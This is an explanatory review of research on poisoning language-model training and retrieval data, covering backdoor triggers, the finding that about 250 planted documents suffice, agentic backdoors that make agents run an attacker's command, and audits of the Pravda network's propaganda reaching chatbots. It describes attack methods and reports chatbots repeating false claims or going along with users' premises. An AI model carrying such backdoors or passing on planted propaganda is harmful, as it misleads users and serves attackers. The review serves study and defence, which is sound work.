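The researchers bought a few lapsed domains and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have altered. They served no pictures from the domains and did not tamper with anyone else's data. They also searched two of the collections for signs that somebody had already tried such an attack, and found none.

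After the warning, maintainers of six of the ten collections added cryptographic hashes, fingerprints that no longer match if a file changes, and the researchers added a hash check to the most popular download tool. The researchers also told Wikipedia about a related weakness. Developers train language models on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a snapshot can preserve vandalism that editors remove soon afterwards. The researchers estimated that an attacker could get changes into 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles this way, although bans and limits on editing would probably keep the real figure lower.

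A strict hash check rejects images that have only been resized or re-encoded, which websites do often. One collection listed 3.3 million images in 2018, and 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. The check would therefore discard more than half of the images still online, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Three large collections that appeared after the warning had no hashes.

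A hash also protects a page only against changes made after it was listed, so it doesn't help if the page was already bad. A general crawl of the web has no trusted original to compare against. For language models, the fixes therefore left open how much planted text an attacker would need.

### From a percentage to a number

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) mostly assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1 percent, and found that 0.001 percent was enough to make a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger. Percentages reassure developers of large models, since 0.1 percent of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens. But Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on about 100 billion tokens, so their experiments could not show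 whether an attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned data or just the number of poisoned documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the number of planted documents from their share of the training data. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each size got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power well, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through each corpus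 and ran every combination three times.

Each planted document started as ordinary text, then had the trigger, then random tokens. To tell whether the trigger made a model write gibberish, the researchers measured perplexity, which is the training loss averaged over N tokens and put through an exponential:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens))

The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. A perplexity of 50 means the tokens were about as hard to predict as a pick from 50 equally likely ones.

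The attack failed at every model size with 100 planted documents but worked at every size with 250, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the standard corpus for the smallest model, with 600 million parameters, and 0.00016 percent for the largest, with 13 billion. The largest model still learned the behaviour at least as well as the smallest.

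The smallest model was, if anything, the hardest to poison. Charts in Anthropic's account of the study show that with 250 planted documents, the trigger raised the smallest model's perplexity by about 240 at the end of training, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest models. With 500 documents, the increases were similar across all four model sizes.

The charts also show that perplexity changed little at first, then jumped once a model had seen somewhere between 100 and 250 planted documents. For a given model size, the jump came at about the same count whether the researchers had halved or doubled the clean text. The figure of 250 was only the smallest number they tried that got past the jump.

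### German on cue

Gibberish is an easy behavior to plant, because the model only has to stop producing coherent text. Souly and colleagues therefore tried to plant a more specific behavior, switching from English to German after a trigger. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had saved copies at many points during its training. The researchers could resume training from one of these copies and mix in planted passages, which took much less computation than starting again.

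They varied the planted share of the training text from 0.1 to 5 percent, and success again depended mainly on how many planted passages the model had been trained on. In another test, they took copies of the model from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway, and almost the end, and trained each on batches of only planted passages. (A batch is the set of texts a model processes before its parameters are next adjusted.) Four batches were enough for a high success rate in all three cases, although the last copy had already been trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

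Four batches contained about 4,100 passages, though, many more than 250. The researchers found that a model needed more planted text when it was packed densely into each batch, and they suspect the number of separate adjustments to the model matters as well as the number of documents. A few hundred documents spread over a web corpus would rarely share a batch, so 250 is probably the more realistic figure for pretraining, though this depends on how training is set up.

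The backdoor faded slowly when the researchers continued training on clean text alone. The speed varied with how they had mixed in the planted passages, but they did not think three comparisons were enough to explain why. Training aimed at the behaviour itself worked much better. When they taught the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, the trigger almost stopped working. However, that training was nearly the opposite of the planted behaviour, and a developer who does not know what was planted cannot target it as precisely.

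The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example conversations. Souly and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Raising the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many planted ones it took. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service, switching to German took between 50 and 90 planted examples to work more than 80 percent of the time, over the same range of totals. They fitted a formula to those results:

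success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^b)

Here n is the total number of examples and b is the number of planted ones. As b grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 1. According to the formula, raising n from 1,000 to 100,000 adds only about five to the b needed for any given success rate. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit as well. Making each adjustment during training sixteen times smaller had a far larger effect, raising the number of planted examples needed from 20 to 90.

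Fine-tuning data is less exposed to strangers than web text, because companies often buy it from contractors or write it themselves. These results therefore apply more to a dishonest contractor than to someone publishing web pages.

### Why a fixed number can be enough

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which could make up for the planted documents being a smaller share of the corpus. This is probably part of the answer, but it cannot be all of it, because the number of planted documents needed also stayed about the same when they kept the model the same size and gave it four times as much clean text.

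A simpler explanation, which the paper does not test, is that only the planted documents show the model what follows the trigger during pretraining. If the trigger occurs 250 times and gibberish follows every time, the idealised fraction k/n from the first section is 250/250, or 1. Doubling the corpus leaves that fraction at 1, because the new text does not contain the trigger.

An ordinary subject is different because planted documents compete with other documents about it. If 250 planted documents make a claim about a subject that 10,000 others also cover, they are about 2.4 percent of the documents on it. If the corpus doubles and the number of planted documents stays the same, their share falls to about 1.2 percent.

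This explanation does not account for why 100 documents failed, since 100/100 is also 1. A model evidently needs a certain number of adjustments before it picks up the pattern. The explanation also does not account for why a backdoor fades under clean training. Adjustments made for other text presumably disturb what the model learned about the trigger, even if the trigger never appears in that text.

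This view fits the fact that these backdoors are hard to notice. Ordinary test questions do not contain the trigger, so they never set off the behaviour. A poisoned copy of Pythia scored within about one percentage point of the original on standard tests.

The explanation also predicts that a fixed number should stop being enough once planted text has to compete with clean text, and there is some evidence for this. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, looked at general damage, meaning how much worse a model predicts clean text after training on a partly corrupted corpus. In their experiments the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed

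Δ ≈ C·ε^a

where ε is the corrupted share of the corpus, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. The same amount of bad text therefore does less general damage in a bigger corpus. Facts that a model already knows also put up resistance. When Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued training models on text about such facts, the models came to prefer the false version in only 5 to 9 percent of cases if a tenth of the text was false, and in more than 55 percent if nine-tenths was.

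### False claims without a trigger

A false claim can do harm without a trigger, since it can affect anyone who asks about the subject. In the best-known experiment on this, Alber, Yang and colleagues added AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile, a public training corpus, and trained models on the result (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system whose neurosurgeon Eric Oermann led the work, replacing as little as 0.001 percent of the training data significantly raised the risk of harmful medical answers.

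The increase was a modest 4.8 percent for prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of the field. More worryingly, the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard tests, so a hospital choosing a model by its scores would have had no warning. The researchers also built a program that checks a model's answers against a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content, but about a fifth of what it flagged was a false alarm.

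People could cite this study on either side of the argument about share. The planted articles made up only 0.001 percent of the corpus, but any given medical topic also takes up only a small part of a corpus. If 0.01 percent of the text had been about the topic, the planted articles would have added a tenth to that amount. Their share of the whole corpus doesn't measure how much other text on the topic they competed with.

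Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested whether models use false claims they have learned for more than answering direct questions. They further trained eight models, the largest with 48 billion parameters, on text that included 1,000 false statements about each of several capital cities, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. Asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100 percent of comparisons. The researchers then used a game in which a fixed rule picked the capital from eight cities based on a model's yes-or-no answers. The false capital came up only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements. A model can apparently repeat a planted falsehood almost every time it is asked directly without relying on it much elsewhere. But the false training also led to other wrong picks, and overall accuracy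 in the game fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points.

Their second experiment used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on the false posts and prompted it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. After this training, 15 of its 36 answers contained the claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on unrelated text.

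Only seven of the 15 answers gave the false number, 183, so a fact-checker who searched for it would have missed the other eight. To find out whether the number or the wording had taught the model the story, the researchers rewrote the posts to vary each separately. Posts that used the phrase "arrests for arson" produced the false claim in 58.3 percent of answers, even when they gave the correct number, 24. The model never made the false claim when the posts kept the false number but described charges over deliberate fires instead.

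In the bushfire experiment, a model learned a slanted story from just 100 short passages, but the conditions were favourable. The passages made up 1.76 percent of the extra training, about 11,000 times the share that planted text had in the training of Souly and colleagues' largest model. They also came after ordinary pretraining, and newer text tends to have more influence. The same passages might have no effect in a full pretraining corpus, so the experiment gives only limited support to the view that a few documents are enough for false claims too.

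### Harder behaviours and larger models

The finding about 250 documents has been generalized beyond the experiments behind it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, states as a rule that the number of planted samples matters, rather than the rate. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) is more careful, noting that the 250 documents produced gibberish in models much smaller than today's leading ones. In the pretraining results, a trigger made models produce gibberish or switch languages. Those results do not show whether a fixed number of documents could shift a model's political opinions, though Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) offer some early evidence on that question in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*.

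More complicated behaviours seem to need many more documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, including planted text meant to make an agent run an attacker's command when it met a trigger. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The planted text made up 0.1 percent of the corpus, or about 500,000 short documents. When the trigger looked like an ordinary file path, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of prompts, compared with 10.5 percent when the trigger was a string of rare symbols placed in an unrelated task.

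The researchers then reduced the planted text. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish, the rare-symbol trigger worked on 1.4 percent of prompts. The exact figure means little, because it comes from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as many documents scored only 0.8 percent. The comparison is also not quite fair, because Hu and colleagues used shorter documents and tested their agents after post-training. Still, a few hundred documents would probably have achieved little. But even a 1.4 percent success rate could be useful to an attacker if thousands of people use the agent, and the agents never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger.

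The attack succeeded more often on larger models. With the file-path trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1 percent at 600 million parameters to 51.9 percent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 percent at 4 billion. All three models were trained on the same corpus, so the increase must come from the models themselves. Hu and colleagues expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable, but this extrapolates far beyond 4 billion parameters.

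Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind that trains a model larger than 13 billion parameters from scratch. Studies that plant behaviours in bigger models give mixed results. *ToxScreen* (2026) covers models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. A backdoor that makes a model misclassify text worked well at the largest size. A backdoor that changes the sentiment of a model's answers, which is closer to what a propagandist would want, worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed completely at 7 and 70 billion.

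Anthropic took part in the 250-document study but doubts that the result helps attackers much. It argues that the number of planted examples was never attackers' main constraint, since an attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer. It says their main difficulty was getting text they controlled into a developer's training data. Souly and colleagues skipped that step by putting the documents there themselves.

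## The view that the danger is overstated

The best-known suspected attempt to get planted text to chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of websites that pose as news outlets and reprint pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Much of the alarm about planted text comes from a report that the network had "infected" Western chatbots. Researchers who tested that claim got far lower numbers, and their results account for much of the scepticism.

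### A news network with hardly any readers

The Pravda network, named after the Russian word for truth and also called Portal Kombat by researchers, started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In early 2025 it had about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries, and it had published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) counted nearly 300 active sites and 6.3 million articles in 2025. The sites copy and translate material from Russian state media, officials and friendly influencers, and produce no journalism of their own.

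Hardly anyone seems to read what the network publishes. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, inferred that the network was writing for machines. It called the tactic of publishing in bulk so that chatbots pick up the text and repeat it "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). People have since used the term both for text that a model learns in training and for pages that a chatbot looks up, which has confused the argument.

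There is little evidence about the motive of Pravda's operators. Reports often quote John Mark Dougan, a former deputy sheriff from Florida who fled to Moscow. He told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan ran his own group of fake news sites, and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, ties him to a different operation called Storm-1516. His speech shows that the idea was circulating in Moscow, but not much about what Pravda's operators want. They may have other reasons to run a site without readers. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents links to the network on Wikipedia and X, so the operators may want pages that other people will cite as if they were independent sources. Or a contractor may be producing the pages because it is paid by volume.

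### Thirty-three percent and five percent

A NewsGuard report caused the alarm. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) wrote that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time. According to DW, they tested 15 claims and asked about each in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from somebody trying to spread it. That makes 450 answers. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the claim in 33.5 percent of answers, debunked it in 48.2 percent and gave an inconclusive answer in the rest.

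Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Manchester and Bern, running each prompt four times per chatbot in each city, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 percent) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers (8 percent), and used the link to support a false claim in only four of those.

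Part of the gap comes from the choice of claims. Alyukov and colleagues took five of their prompts from NewsGuard. Three more lowered the average because they concerned broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked. The last five closely followed very specific Pravda stories, about biological laboratories in Armenia, for example. But the mix of claims cannot explain the whole gap. The five NewsGuard prompts produced 160 answers, so even if all 21 false answers had come from them, the rate would have been only 13 percent.

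Some of the rest probably comes from prompts that NewsGuard wrote in the role of a would-be propagandist. If someone asks a chatbot to write an article promoting a hoax, the request already contains the hoax, so the chatbot can comply without having encountered a Pravda page. Such a prompt mostly tests whether a chatbot will refuse to write propaganda. The 33 percent combines these prompts with neutral and leading questions, which Sadeghi told DW also drew out false claims, though less often.

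The choice of chatbots also affects the results. The Decoder reports that when NewsGuard tested ten of them on general news claims in August 2025, the rates ranged from 10 percent for Claude to almost 57 percent for Inflection's chatbot. With differences that large, an average is a poor guide to any one chatbot. The companies had also had six weeks to react to NewsGuard's publicity before Alyukov and colleagues ran their test.

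The two teams also disagree about how to classify answers. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer as a failure only if it confirmed the false claim. About ten answers that cited Pravda described "conflicting reports", which could easily leave a reader thinking that the claim might be true. Counting those as failures would raise the rate only from 5 to about 7 percent. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard's published breakdown doesn't support this, since it has a separate category for debunking. But NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or its coding scheme, so outsiders can't check how it classified borderline cases.

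The 5 percent figure is also uncertain because it rests on 13 questions, each asked 32 times. Repeating a question shows how much a chatbot's answers to it vary, but a different set of 13 questions might well have given a different figure.

### When nobody else has written about it

Alyukov and colleagues think the few bad results they found came from data voids, a concept Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd developed for search engines. All 34 citations of Pravda came in answers to narrowly worded prompts, 14 to NewsGuard's and 20 to the researchers' own. Prompts about broad claims produced none. If they are right, a user will see the network's material only after asking something very specific about a poorly covered subject, and will be misled only if the chatbot's safeguards also fail.

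A chatbot can lack reliable sources on a subject that journalists have covered well, because many newspapers restrict access while state media is free. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) also describes this imbalance. NewsGuard found that 67 percent of top news sites ask chatbots not to access them.

It is less clear that voids are an alternative to grooming, because both explanations predict that chatbots would cite Pravda on obscure subjects. Alyukov and colleagues reason that if grooming had worked, chatbots would have cited Pravda in response to every kind of prompt. But flooding ought to work best where it has the least competition, as Waight and colleagues' idea of language exclusivity implies. Alyukov and colleagues add that Pravda translates everything, whereas someone trying to exploit voids would concentrate on niche stories. But an operator who publishes millions of articles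 about everything doesn't need to look for voids, because some of the articles will land in them anyway.

Another difficulty is that Gemini produced 14 of the study's 21 false answers, but nearly all the citations of Pravda came from Copilot. A void that leads a chatbot to Pravda explains Copilot's citations much better than it explains Gemini's mistakes. Gemini might have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training or gone along with the question. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the chatbots were making things up, partly because several of them gave the same false answer to the same prompt. But chatbots that tend to agree with the user would also make the same mistake.

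People can also create a data void deliberately, by inventing something. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) gives the example of Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 instructor who, according to Russian state media, died in a missile strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. Before the story appeared, the only Jepp Hansen mentioned online was an obscure 19th-century immigrant to the United States, so nearly everything a chatbot could find about a pilot of that name was the hoax. Meta's and You.com's chatbots both repeated it. Manipulation and the data void are not competing explanations in this case, since the manipulation created the void.

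*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the nonprofit Global Disinformation Index, set out to test a worst case. Researchers built questions from claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely mention, such as the capture of a Ukrainian village called Volnoye. They put the questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large with web search. Each model gave 128 answers on false or contested claims and repeated the claim in about 70 percent of them. That 70 percent includes answers that attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and warned that nobody had confirmed it. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48 percent of the answers that repeated it, or about 34 percent of all 128. Claude did so in 28 percent of the answers that repeated it, or about 20 percent of all 128.

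Those rates are still high. How much they matter depends on how often people ask such questions:

overall rate = v × (rate in voids) + (1 − v) × (rate elsewhere)

where v is the share of users' questions that fall into a void. If v were one in a thousand, a figure chosen only for illustration, Mistral's 34 percent would add about one false answer in 3,000. The AI companies have the records needed to estimate v, and Alyukov and colleagues ask them to release aggregated data on how people use chatbots.

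### Larger audits and ordinary questions

The biggest audit so far supports the sceptics. In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) argue that earlier audits used too few questions, chose them in ways outsiders could not inspect, and neglected the randomness of chatbots' answers. They wrote software to generate questions from documented Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine. They put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reports that fewer than 10 percent of answers agreed with Kremlin narratives even when the question came from the propaganda, and that the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When models presented the Kremlin's view, they challenged it more than half the time.

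No model did best on every measure. Gemini cited no Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's version, and ChatGPT seldom agreed with it. As with Copilot and Gemini in the smaller study, the sources a chatbot cited did not reliably indicate whether its answers agreed with them.

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, measured only citations. Four chatbots each answered 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in five European languages. Of the 300 answers, 18 percent cited Russian state media or other sources attributed to the Russian state. The rate was 11 percent for neutral questions, 18 percent for biased ones and 24 percent for prompts that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Only two links in all the answers led to the Pravda network.

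Millions of articles produced only two links, which is evidence against the view that sheer volume had captured the chatbots. But the result doesn't fit the data void account well either. The neutral questions were about subjects that newspapers have covered heavily, such as the main obstacles to peace, and the chatbots still cited Russian state sources in about one answer in nine. Some of those citations may be reasonable, since a reader who wants to know what Russia is demanding might want to see a Russian source. Others were harder to defend. When asked for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT cited an RT article reposted on an Azerbaijani website, which a filter on RT's own address would have missed.

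The think tank Demos got worse results with claims from a single source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports in *Дослідження* (2026) that of 3,000 answers from five models, about one in six supported the foundation's claims, 31 percent used them without saying where they came from, and 52 percent rebutted them.

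NewsGuard's later audits of general news claims weaken the case against Pravda. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a failure rate of more than 28 percent for 11 chatbots tested in January 2026 on ten false claims then in the news, down from 35 percent in August 2025. These rates suggest that chatbots repeat all kinds of false claims about as often as they repeat Pravda's. Much of the original 33 percent may therefore reflect a general tendency to repeat new false claims, whoever started them. Because the later audits did not test Pravda's claims, the drop from 33 to 28 percent does not mean that the network is losing influence.

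Search engines also pass on foreign propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint test with NewsGuard, found that chatbots failed less often than search engines and cited state-aligned sites about as often. The test was arguably stricter for chatbots, because a chatbot could fail by leaving a false premise unchallenged, while a search failed only if every relevant link on the first page gave false information.

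The reassuring results come from languages with large news industries. Alyukov and colleagues tested only in English, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue tested in five such languages. Sadeghi describes tests by *The Times* and a Nordic research group in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. If the problem is caused by voids, where chatbots have few reliable sources to draw on, it is most likely to appear in these languages.

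### Looked up or learned

None of these audits shows that Pravda changed what any model learned. News reports were unclear about this from the start. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) described the articles as part of the training data, whereas Sadeghi and Blachez had referred to the chatbots' "retrieved data".

Most of what the audits found seems to come from chatbots retrieving web pages rather than from their training. In late April 2026, Marchl and colleagues tested Claude on false claims that had appeared since January, which left little time to crawl the pages and train a model on them. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, saw some chatbots correct themselves within days, often citing its own articles, and companies do not retrain their models that fast. The Decoder reports that between August 2024 and August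 2025, as chatbots gained web search, the rate of false answers in NewsGuard's tests rose from 18 to 35 percent, while refusals fell from 31 percent to zero. Chatbots that used to decline questions about breaking news now search the web for answers and sometimes find unreliable pages.

Volume has a different effect in retrieval, where a search tool passes the model only a few pages and the number ranked below them doesn't matter. In the PoisonedRAG experiment, five malicious texts per question produced the attacker's answer 90 to 97 percent of the time, even in a database of millions of documents. Publishing millions of articles therefore helps an attacker mainly by covering more of the questions people might ask.

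Copying also lets a claim reach a model by more than one route. When the GDI researchers stopped Claude from using 191 known sites, the number of answers in which those sites appeared in its results fell from 30 of 34 to 1. But Claude agreed with the false claim in 13 of the 34 answers, compared with 10 before. The numbers are too small to show that blocking made no difference, but they suggest that the claims were reaching Claude by other routes. Sadeghi also found in May 2025 that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but kept repeating its stories from other sources.

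Pravda's text may also have affected training, since some of its pages are in Common Crawl, but these audits could not have detected that. Training on a claim might even make a model more likely to accept a page that repeats it, in which case a single answer would combine the two effects.

### Accurate and one-sided

All the audits that measured agreement looked for false claims or Kremlin narratives. A propagandist could avoid falsehoods and simply supply true facts that favour one side. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested whether this works through retrieval. They built a database of about 52,000 documents and added accurate articles that argued for only one side of 42 controversial topics. Two people checked a sample of 252 added articles and ended up judging every one both verifiable and one-sided. For each topic, the planted share was

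r = n / (N + n)

where n is the number of added articles, between two and seven, and N the number of for-and-against articles already there. A language model then answered 210 questions using the five documents that the search ranked highest, and another model scored each answer as +1 (for), 0 (neutral) or −1 (against).

When the added articles made up 6.4 percent of the debate on average, the mean score was +0.12 if they argued for a position and −0.13 if they argued against it. At 18.9 percent, the scores were +0.37 and −0.33. Scores for four other models moved in the same directions. Reserving places for both sides, with two articles for, two against and one neutral, reduced the slant from +0.37 to +0.15, and an instruction to weigh both sides brought it down to +0.02.

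The researchers told the models to answer only from the five documents and not to refuse because the evidence was thin. A commercial chatbot can also draw on what it already knows, so its answers would probably shift less. Still, the experiment suggests that chatbots can pick up slant, which fact-checking audits miss. Pravda mostly reprints state media, and a good deal of that is presumably slanted rather than made up, so a chatbot could reject every false claim NewsGuard tests and still pass on the slant.

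### Whether alarm helps the propagandists

Alyukov and colleagues also object to the alarm itself. Kremlin campaigns, they say, often exaggerate their influence to confuse researchers and justify their budgets. Dougan, for example, has boasted that his websites "infected approximately 35 per cent of all worldwide artificial intelligence", according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). The figure is meaningless as stated, though it is close to the rates at which chatbots failed NewsGuard's tests. Another Russian campaign, Operation Overload, swamped fact-checkers with requests to debunk its fakes, making their attention part of the operation. Alyukov and colleagues cite research suggesting that panic about disinformation makes people trust reliable news less and support repressive policies more. They also worry that this panic draws attention from more routine abuses of AI,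 such as writing phishing emails.

Press coverage could even help the network directly. Search engines rank a page partly by how many others link to it, and articles exposing Pravda often link to its sites. Marchl and colleagues asked Marc Faddoul, who runs the auditing group AI Forensics, why Claude was citing Russian propaganda more often than before. He suggested that these links could push the sites up the search results that chatbots use. But the increase itself is doubtful, because Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in three of 20 answers to typical users' questions, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 38 percent.

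The argument about alarm is a good reason to publish careful numbers and leave out the links, but it doesn't affect how large the danger is, since a warning can be both correct and useful to the people it warns about. Alarm can also benefit people at home. NewsGuard sells AI companies a data feed of false claims to guard against. Greene and Shapiro, who think the danger has been exaggerated, are seeking funding for auditing tools like theirs.

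### What would settle it

A better audit would first separate the effect of training from that of retrieval. Researchers could collect a few hundred false claims that appeared only on Pravda sites, early enough for a model to have been trained on them, and write equally specific and plausible claims that nobody has published. If a model with web search switched off agreed with Pravda's claims more often than with the unpublished ones, training would be the likely reason. If it agreed with both equally often, it would just be agreeing with whatever it was asked about. Running the same questions with search on, and recording the pages the chatbot retrieved, would show how much retrieval adds.

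The audit would also need to ask each question many times, because a chatbot's answers can vary. Alyukov and colleagues found that two runs of the same prompt fell into different categories 3 to 4 percent of the time for most chatbots and 17 percent of the time for Gemini. Mistral, asked eight times whether Russia had taken Volnoye, gave answers ranging from denial to flat confirmation. Some questions should be in small languages, and results for data voids should be reported separately from results for everyday questions, weighted if possible by how often people ask each kind. The researchers would have to publish every prompt and coding rule, and use scorers who don't know which claims come from Pravda.

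If the claims also differed in how many copies Pravda had published and how much others had written on the subject, the same experiment could begin to show which matters more.

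## Whether share or number of documents decides what a model says

Souly and colleagues found that whether a backdoor worked depended on the number of planted documents, not their share of the corpus. But nobody else had written anything about their trigger. It is harder to say what happens when other people have written about the subject and disagree with the planted documents.

There is less evidence on whether the share or the number of documents decides what a model says, and most of it comes from small models. It suggests that a fixed number of planted documents can be enough when almost no other text contradicts them. When a lot of text does, the result seems to depend on the planted documents' share of the text on that subject, which can be very different from their share of the whole corpus.

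### Citroën or Renault

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* describes an attempt to make models favour Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. Graf and colleagues wrote 60 short questions and answers for each pair of companies, all favouring the same company but for different reasons, such as safety, cost or comfort. They mixed 40 of these into the pretraining text, repeating them until they made up a chosen share of the tokens, and kept the other 20 for testing. To test a model, they swapped the two company names in an answer and checked which version the model gave the higher probability. A model with no preference would score about 50 percent.

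The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each on about 40 tokens per parameter. The planted text made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 percent of the tokens. Without it, the models favoured the chosen company 52 to 55 percent of the time. At the highest rate, this rose to between 71 and 74 percent at every size. It made little difference whether the planted text was laid out as a chat or as plain prose. (These are results for base models. Post-training weakened the preference, as the next section explains.)

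At the lowest rate, the shift grew with the model, from 3 points in the smallest to 11 in the largest. If only the planted share mattered, the shift should have stayed the same. But the largest model's corpus was 20 times the size of the smallest model's, so the same rate put 20 times as much planted text in it. Multiplying a model's parameters by 40 and then by the planting rate gives the approximate number of planted tokens. Graf and colleagues do not arrange their results this way, but sorting all 15 by that number reveals a pattern:

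| Planted tokens (approx.) | Model size (parameters) | Planting rate | Shift towards the favoured company (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 |
| 60,000 | 150 million | 0.001% | 4.7 |
| 104,000 | 260 million | 0.001% | 6.5 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | 16.0 |
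| 1.04 million | 260 million | 0.01% | 15.1 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 2.84 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 |
| 6 million | 150 million | 0.1% | 20.1 |
| 10.4 million | 260 million | 0.1% | 19.6 |
| 28.4 million | 709 million | 0.1% | 20.7 |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 |

The shift rises from 3 points at 26,000 planted tokens to 11 at 520,000, and levels off near 20 above roughly 2.6 million. Model size makes little difference. About 260,000 planted tokens moved the smallest model by 9.5 points, and slightly more tokens moved a model eleven times larger by 11.1 points, although they made up a tenth as large a share of its corpus. The number of planted tokens doesn't fully predict the shift, since 600,000 moved one model by 16 points while 520,000 moved a larger one by 11. The smallest shifts may be mostly noise,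 because the researchers had only 20 test questions for each pair of companies.

This result suggests that the number of planted documents matters more than their share, even on subjects that many people write about. But Graf and colleagues enlarged the models and the corpora together, so the larger models' faster learning could have offset the dilution. Separating the two effects would require keeping the model's size fixed and varying the amounts of planted and competing text independently.

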